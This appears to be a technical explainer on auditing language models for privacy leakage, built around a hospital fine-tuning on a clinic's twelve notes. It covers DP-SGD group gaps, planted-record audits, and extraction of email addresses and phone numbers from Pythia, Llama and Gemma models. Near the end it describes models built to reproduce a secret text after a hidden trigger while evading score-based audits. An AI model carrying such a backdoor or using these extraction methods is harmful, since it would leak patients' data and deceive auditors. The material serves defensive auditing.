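| Data and groups | Ordinary training | DP-SGD | DP-SGD with adjusted clipping |
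|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, by digit | 4.92 | 3.54 | 2.92 |
| Census incomes, by gender | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Law school records, by race | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| Face photographs, by ethnicity | 1.75 | 1.19 | 0.74 |

DP-SGD reduced the gap in all four datasets but did not close it. A stricter guarantee reduced it further, to 1.83 points for the digits at ε = 1. In an older type of audit, which uses one threshold for all records, the gap for the digits had appeared to grow, from 2.45 points under ordinary training to 2.63 under DP-SGD. Auditing with a coarse attack can therefore lead to the wrong conclusion about whether private training makes protection more equal.

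Yang and colleagues found that groups with larger gradients during training tended to be more exposed. Their adjusted method therefore clips those groups' gradients more tightly. To keep the privacy guarantee valid, it adds noise to the statistics that set the clipping thresholds and scales the main noise to the largest threshold. The adjustment reduced the gap in nearly every test, but on the digits it also lowered accuracy from 94.5 to 92.6 percent. On the face photographs at ε = 1, the average gap was slightly larger with the adjustment than without it.

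The differences in risk between groups are more informative than the absolute risks. If an auditor has 200 scores with a record and 200 without it, and picks the best threshold after seeing them, the apparent advantage averages about 6 points even when the scores contain no information. The reported risks for the census data were between about 6 and 7 points, so most of that figure could come from choosing the threshold this way. This effect is much the same for all groups, so it largely cancels when one group's risk is subtracted from another's.

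A clinic for a rare disease may well be among the more exposed groups, because unusual notes tend to produce large gradients. The experiments support this only indirectly, since they included no language models and the smallest ethnic group in the face data had 1,692 people.

A low average risk would not show that the clinic is safe as a group either. An audit that removes one note at a time can miss what the twelve notes reveal together, as in the drug sentence example.

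## Testing a model for one particular small group

The hospital can find out by experiment how much its training reveals about the clinic. It would train many models with the twelve notes and many without them, then check how accurately a test can distinguish the two sets. Researchers call this a privacy audit. They usually add artificial records to check a training algorithm in general, but a similar procedure works for a real group.

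### Planting a group

In the audit that Jagielski and colleagues designed, the group consists of k copies of one crafted record. The audit uses the group-privacy lemma in reverse:

1. Make a second dataset in which the k copies replace k ordinary records.
2. Train 500 models on each dataset, score every model on the crafted record, and choose the threshold that separates the two sets best.
3. Train 500 new models on each dataset and count how many pass the threshold.
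4. Replace the true-positive rate with a lower confidence limit and the false-positive rate with an upper one.
5. Divide the first limit by the second, take the logarithm, and divide by k.

The result is a lower bound on epsilon for one record. Step 3 needs new models because testing a threshold on the models used to choose it overstates how well it works. A larger k leaves a stronger trace but also makes step 5 divide by a larger number, so the best k balances the two. Jagielski and colleagues tried 1, 2, 4 and 8 copies and reported the highest bound.

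The table gives their results for a small network that learned to tell T-shirts from trousers, with a clipping threshold of 1.

| Proven epsilon | Measured, fixed starting weights | Measured, random starting weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| 16 | 2.16 | 0.27 |
| Infinite (no noise) | 4.54 | 0.42 |

With fixed starting weights and no noise, the test made no errors and reached the ceiling of 4.54 mentioned earlier. With random starting weights and still no noise, the test measured only 0.42, which an auditor could mistake for strong privacy. The hospital fine-tunes a public model, so the fixed-weights column is closer to its case.

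### What 500 runs can show

Even a perfect test has a ceiling. Suppose it gives no false positives in n runs without the group. The true false-positive rate could still be above zero, and its upper limit at 95 percent confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. For 500 runs, that is about 0.6 percent. If the test also detects the group in all 500 runs that include it, the lower limit on the true-positive rate is 99.4 percent. The largest epsilon the audit can show for the group is then

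ln(0.994 / 0.006) ≈ 5.1.

That is 0.64 per record for a group of eight and 0.43 for the clinic's twelve notes. (Each limit holds with 95 percent confidence, so both hold together with at least 90 percent.)

Dividing by k makes sense when checking a claim about single records. The clinic needs the undivided number because it wants to know how much the model reveals about all twelve notes together.

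To show a group epsilon of E, an auditor needs about 3 · e^E runs on each dataset. If the hospital's model has a guarantee of ε = 2 for each note, the lemma allows a group epsilon of 24 for the clinic. Showing that the training leaks that much would take about 80 billion runs on each dataset. An audit can therefore disprove a false claim of strong privacy, but it cannot confirm that a model leaks as much as a very weak guarantee allows.

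Dividing by k can also underestimate epsilon. Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, prove that for two or more copies, no algorithm with a pure guarantee of ε reaches the full advantage that kε would allow. Suppose the best test for a group of fifty is right 95.9 percent of the time at even odds. The simple formula gives a valid lower bound of 0.063 on the per-record epsilon, but the full curve described earlier gives a higher one of 0.1.

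### Audits with one training run or none

Training most language models a thousand times is impractical. One-run audits therefore train the model once, using a separate coin flip to decide whether to include each of many test records, and measure how many of the flips a test can recover from the finished model. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) describes the resulting lower bounds on epsilon as valid but notes that, for some algorithms, they seem to stay below the true value. One cause is interference between the test records. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) selects records that interfere less with one another, which improves the audit, but audits with many runs still perform better.

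Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, applied this approach to Gemma 3 12B, a Google model that they fine-tuned on Enron emails. They had a language model write 6,000 artificial emails at high temperature, which makes its word choices more random. They added half of these emails to the training data and used the rest as controls. They scored each email by how much fine-tuning raised its log-probability compared with the original model.

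They also repeated the planted emails up to 30 times, which tests how secure a small group's shared secrets are. Repetition only partly imitates the clinic, which sends twelve different notes. The hospital could come closer by inventing clinics with twelve notes each and flipping one coin per clinic to decide whether all its notes go into the training data. With 200 invented clinics, about 100 would be left out as controls, so the audit could not establish a false-positive rate below about 3 percent.

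The result of a test can depend on which text the auditor plants. In one experiment on a smaller Gemma model, Mitchell and colleagues added so little noise that the proven μ was about 13,000, which is too large to give any useful privacy guarantee. Only their own artificial emails showed leakage above μ = 1.35, the level they considered worrying, so an auditor using any of the older kinds of planted text would have passed the model.

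An outsider cannot plant anything in the training data of a model that someone else has already trained. Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run*, instead use documents already known to be members or non-members. In their example, a model ignores its training data, the known members are books from before 2020, and the non-members are books from after 2023. A test can separate the two sets by vocabulary alone and report a false leak. To correct for this, they estimate from each document's content alone how likely it is to be a member, and count only what the model adds to that estimate.

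The proof assumes that the documents and their membership in the training data are independent of one another. The clinic's notes violate that assumption because they enter the training data together, so the insurer could not directly apply the method to the twelve letters.

### A test for the clinic's twelve notes

Suppose the clinic refused to contribute its notes but suspects that the hospital trained an ordinary model on them anyway. An independent auditor gets the released model, the training program and the other 99,988 notes. The published audits were designed for a different question, but the auditor could adapt their methods to test for the clinic's notes.

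The auditor first trains 99 reference models without any of the clinic's twelve notes, each with a different random seed. If only one note were left out, the reference models would still learn whatever it shares with the other eleven.

Next, the auditor chooses control letters that the hospital did not train on, from clinics that treat the same disease. The disease must match because training on related notes can raise the scores of letters outside the training data. The test statistic is the average log-probability per token of the clinic's twelve notes minus that of the controls. The auditor writes down the statistic, the threshold and the number of runs before scoring the released model. Otherwise the auditor could easily try several statistics and report the one that looks most incriminating.

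If the hospital did not use the notes, the released model is one more run of the same program, and its statistic is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100, so it has a 1 percent chance of ranking first. This calculation accounts for the variation between seeds and holds even if the scores are not normally distributed. It requires the auditor's runs to match the hospital's in everything except the seed. If they differ in some other way, the controls remove part of the resulting error, but the 1 percent is no longer exact.

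Finally, the auditor trains 20 models with the twelve notes to measure how often the test detects them. Twelve notes may be just enough, since Banaei and colleagues needed about 13 pairs under favourable conditions. If the test detects the notes in all 20 models, its true detection rate is at least 86 percent, with 95 percent confidence.

| Result | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|
| The released model ranks first | There is evidence that the clinic's notes were in the training data. Without them, this result has a 1 percent chance. |
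| The clinic's notes and the controls both score unusually high, by similar amounts | The hospital may have trained on other notes about the disease. There is no specific evidence about the clinic. |
| The released model does not rank first, and the test detected nearly all 20 models | There is evidence that the notes were not in the training data. |
| The released model does not rank first, and the test detected few of the 20 models | The test cannot settle the question. |
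| The average is ordinary, but one note scores far above the rest | One patient's note may have been in the data. This needs a separate test. |

If the auditor initially believed there was a 1 percent chance that the hospital used the notes, a first place would raise that to only about 50 percent, not 99 percent, even if the test never missed notes that had been used.

The auditor should also report the group result separately from any claim about one patient. The statistic is an average, so it could be high even if the hospital used only eight of the twelve notes. The auditor can apply a positive result to every note only if they know that the hospital used either all of them or none. To test each note while keeping the overall chance of a false accusation at 5 percent, the auditor would need a threshold of 0.05/12 for each note, which requires at least 239 reference models.

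### Why a negative result is weak evidence of safety

If the hospital used the notes with the clinic's consent, it already knows that they were in the data and instead wants to know whether anyone else could tell. If its test detects the notes in none of 20 models trained with them, the test's true detection rate could still be as high as 14 percent, and another test might do much better.

Audits often give estimates of epsilon far below the guarantee they are checking. *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (2026) reports one setting in which an audit of a one-billion-parameter Pythia model with ε = 5 gave an estimate of about 0.09. The true value could lie anywhere between the two. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) explains that to measure epsilon exactly, an auditor would have to find the best combination of dataset, planted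 record and test, which is not always possible in practice.

Jagielski and colleagues compare audits to attempts at breaking a cipher. A successful attack proves that the cipher is weak, while a failed one adds some confidence but does not show that future attacks will fail. Mitchell and colleagues likewise call a finding of low leakage "a necessary but often insufficient condition" for considering a model private.

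Tests that rely on the probability a model gives to a text also miss some leaks. Che and colleagues built models that reproduce a secret text after a special trigger but give it no unusual probability under normal scoring. Building such a model requires a dishonest party who controls the training, so the hospital is unlikely to do it by accident. But an auditor who does not trust the hospital cannot rely on scores alone.

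### One exposed patient in an ordinary group

An average over twelve notes can hide a serious leak about one of them. Suppose scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.03, and training raised one note's score by 0.10 and left the other eleven unchanged. That note's score rises by more than three standard deviations, but the group's average rises by only 0.008, less than one standard deviation of the average.

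Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, found that attacks on diagnostic models succeeded almost perfectly on some patients even when their overall performance was close to guessing. Patients from underrepresented groups, including groups defined by disease, were more exposed. The Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2026) reports that the researchers want developers to assess the risk to each patient before releasing a model. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) makes a similar recommendation, although its membership test on health records did not clearly separate training records from others.

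A language model can also disclose the contents of a record, which is worse than revealing that the record was in the training data. In the extraction test by Maricato described earlier, the attacker knew the text just before an email address or telephone number. Given 32 attempts per document, the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model reproduced the exact identifier for 83 of 500 training documents, or 16.6 percent.

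The rate was 21.3 percent for email addresses and 9.5 percent for telephone numbers. It was 35.8 percent in code and 12.1 percent in prose. The overall rate rose with model size, from 5.6 percent at 410 million parameters. If each of the clinic's notes independently had the 12.1 percent risk for prose, the chance that at least one leaked would be 79 percent. This figure is only an illustration, because the hospital's model and data are different.

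Maricato's control, an unrelated prompt, rules out strings that the model produces whatever the prompt. The model could still have learned an address from another document, or guessed it from a name and employer in the prompt. Only testing a model trained without the document could settle that, though anyone who reads the output learns the address either way.

Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, controlled the number of copies directly by planting email addresses and telephone numbers in fine-tuning data between 1 and 50 times. Their attacker again knew the text preceding each one. With ordinary training and ten copies, the attack recovered 64 percent of the addresses and numbers from Llama 3.2 1B and 88 percent from Gemma 2 2B, but almost none from Gemma 3 1B. If a patient's telephone number appeared in all twelve notes,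 the risk would therefore depend heavily on which public model the hospital had fine-tuned.

Membership scores were poor at predicting which planted values would be extracted. The best score had an AUC of 0.69 for separating extracted values from the rest, and a score designed specifically for membership inference had an AUC of 0.54.

With DP-SGD at ε = 5, Noor and colleagues recovered nothing in 9,600 attempts, even at 50 copies. At that ε and their δ of 10⁻⁵, the lemma gives no limit for four or more copies, so they observed much stronger protection than it guarantees. They caution that this does not prove extraction impossible, and only 80 of the planted values had 50 copies.

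The hospital can run the same kind of check on the clinic's notes. It would prompt the released model with the text before each patient's name or telephone number, sample many continuations, and do the same with reference models trained without the clinic's notes. If only the released model produces a patient's identifier, the hospital should treat it as a likely leak about that patient, even if the group's average looks ordinary.
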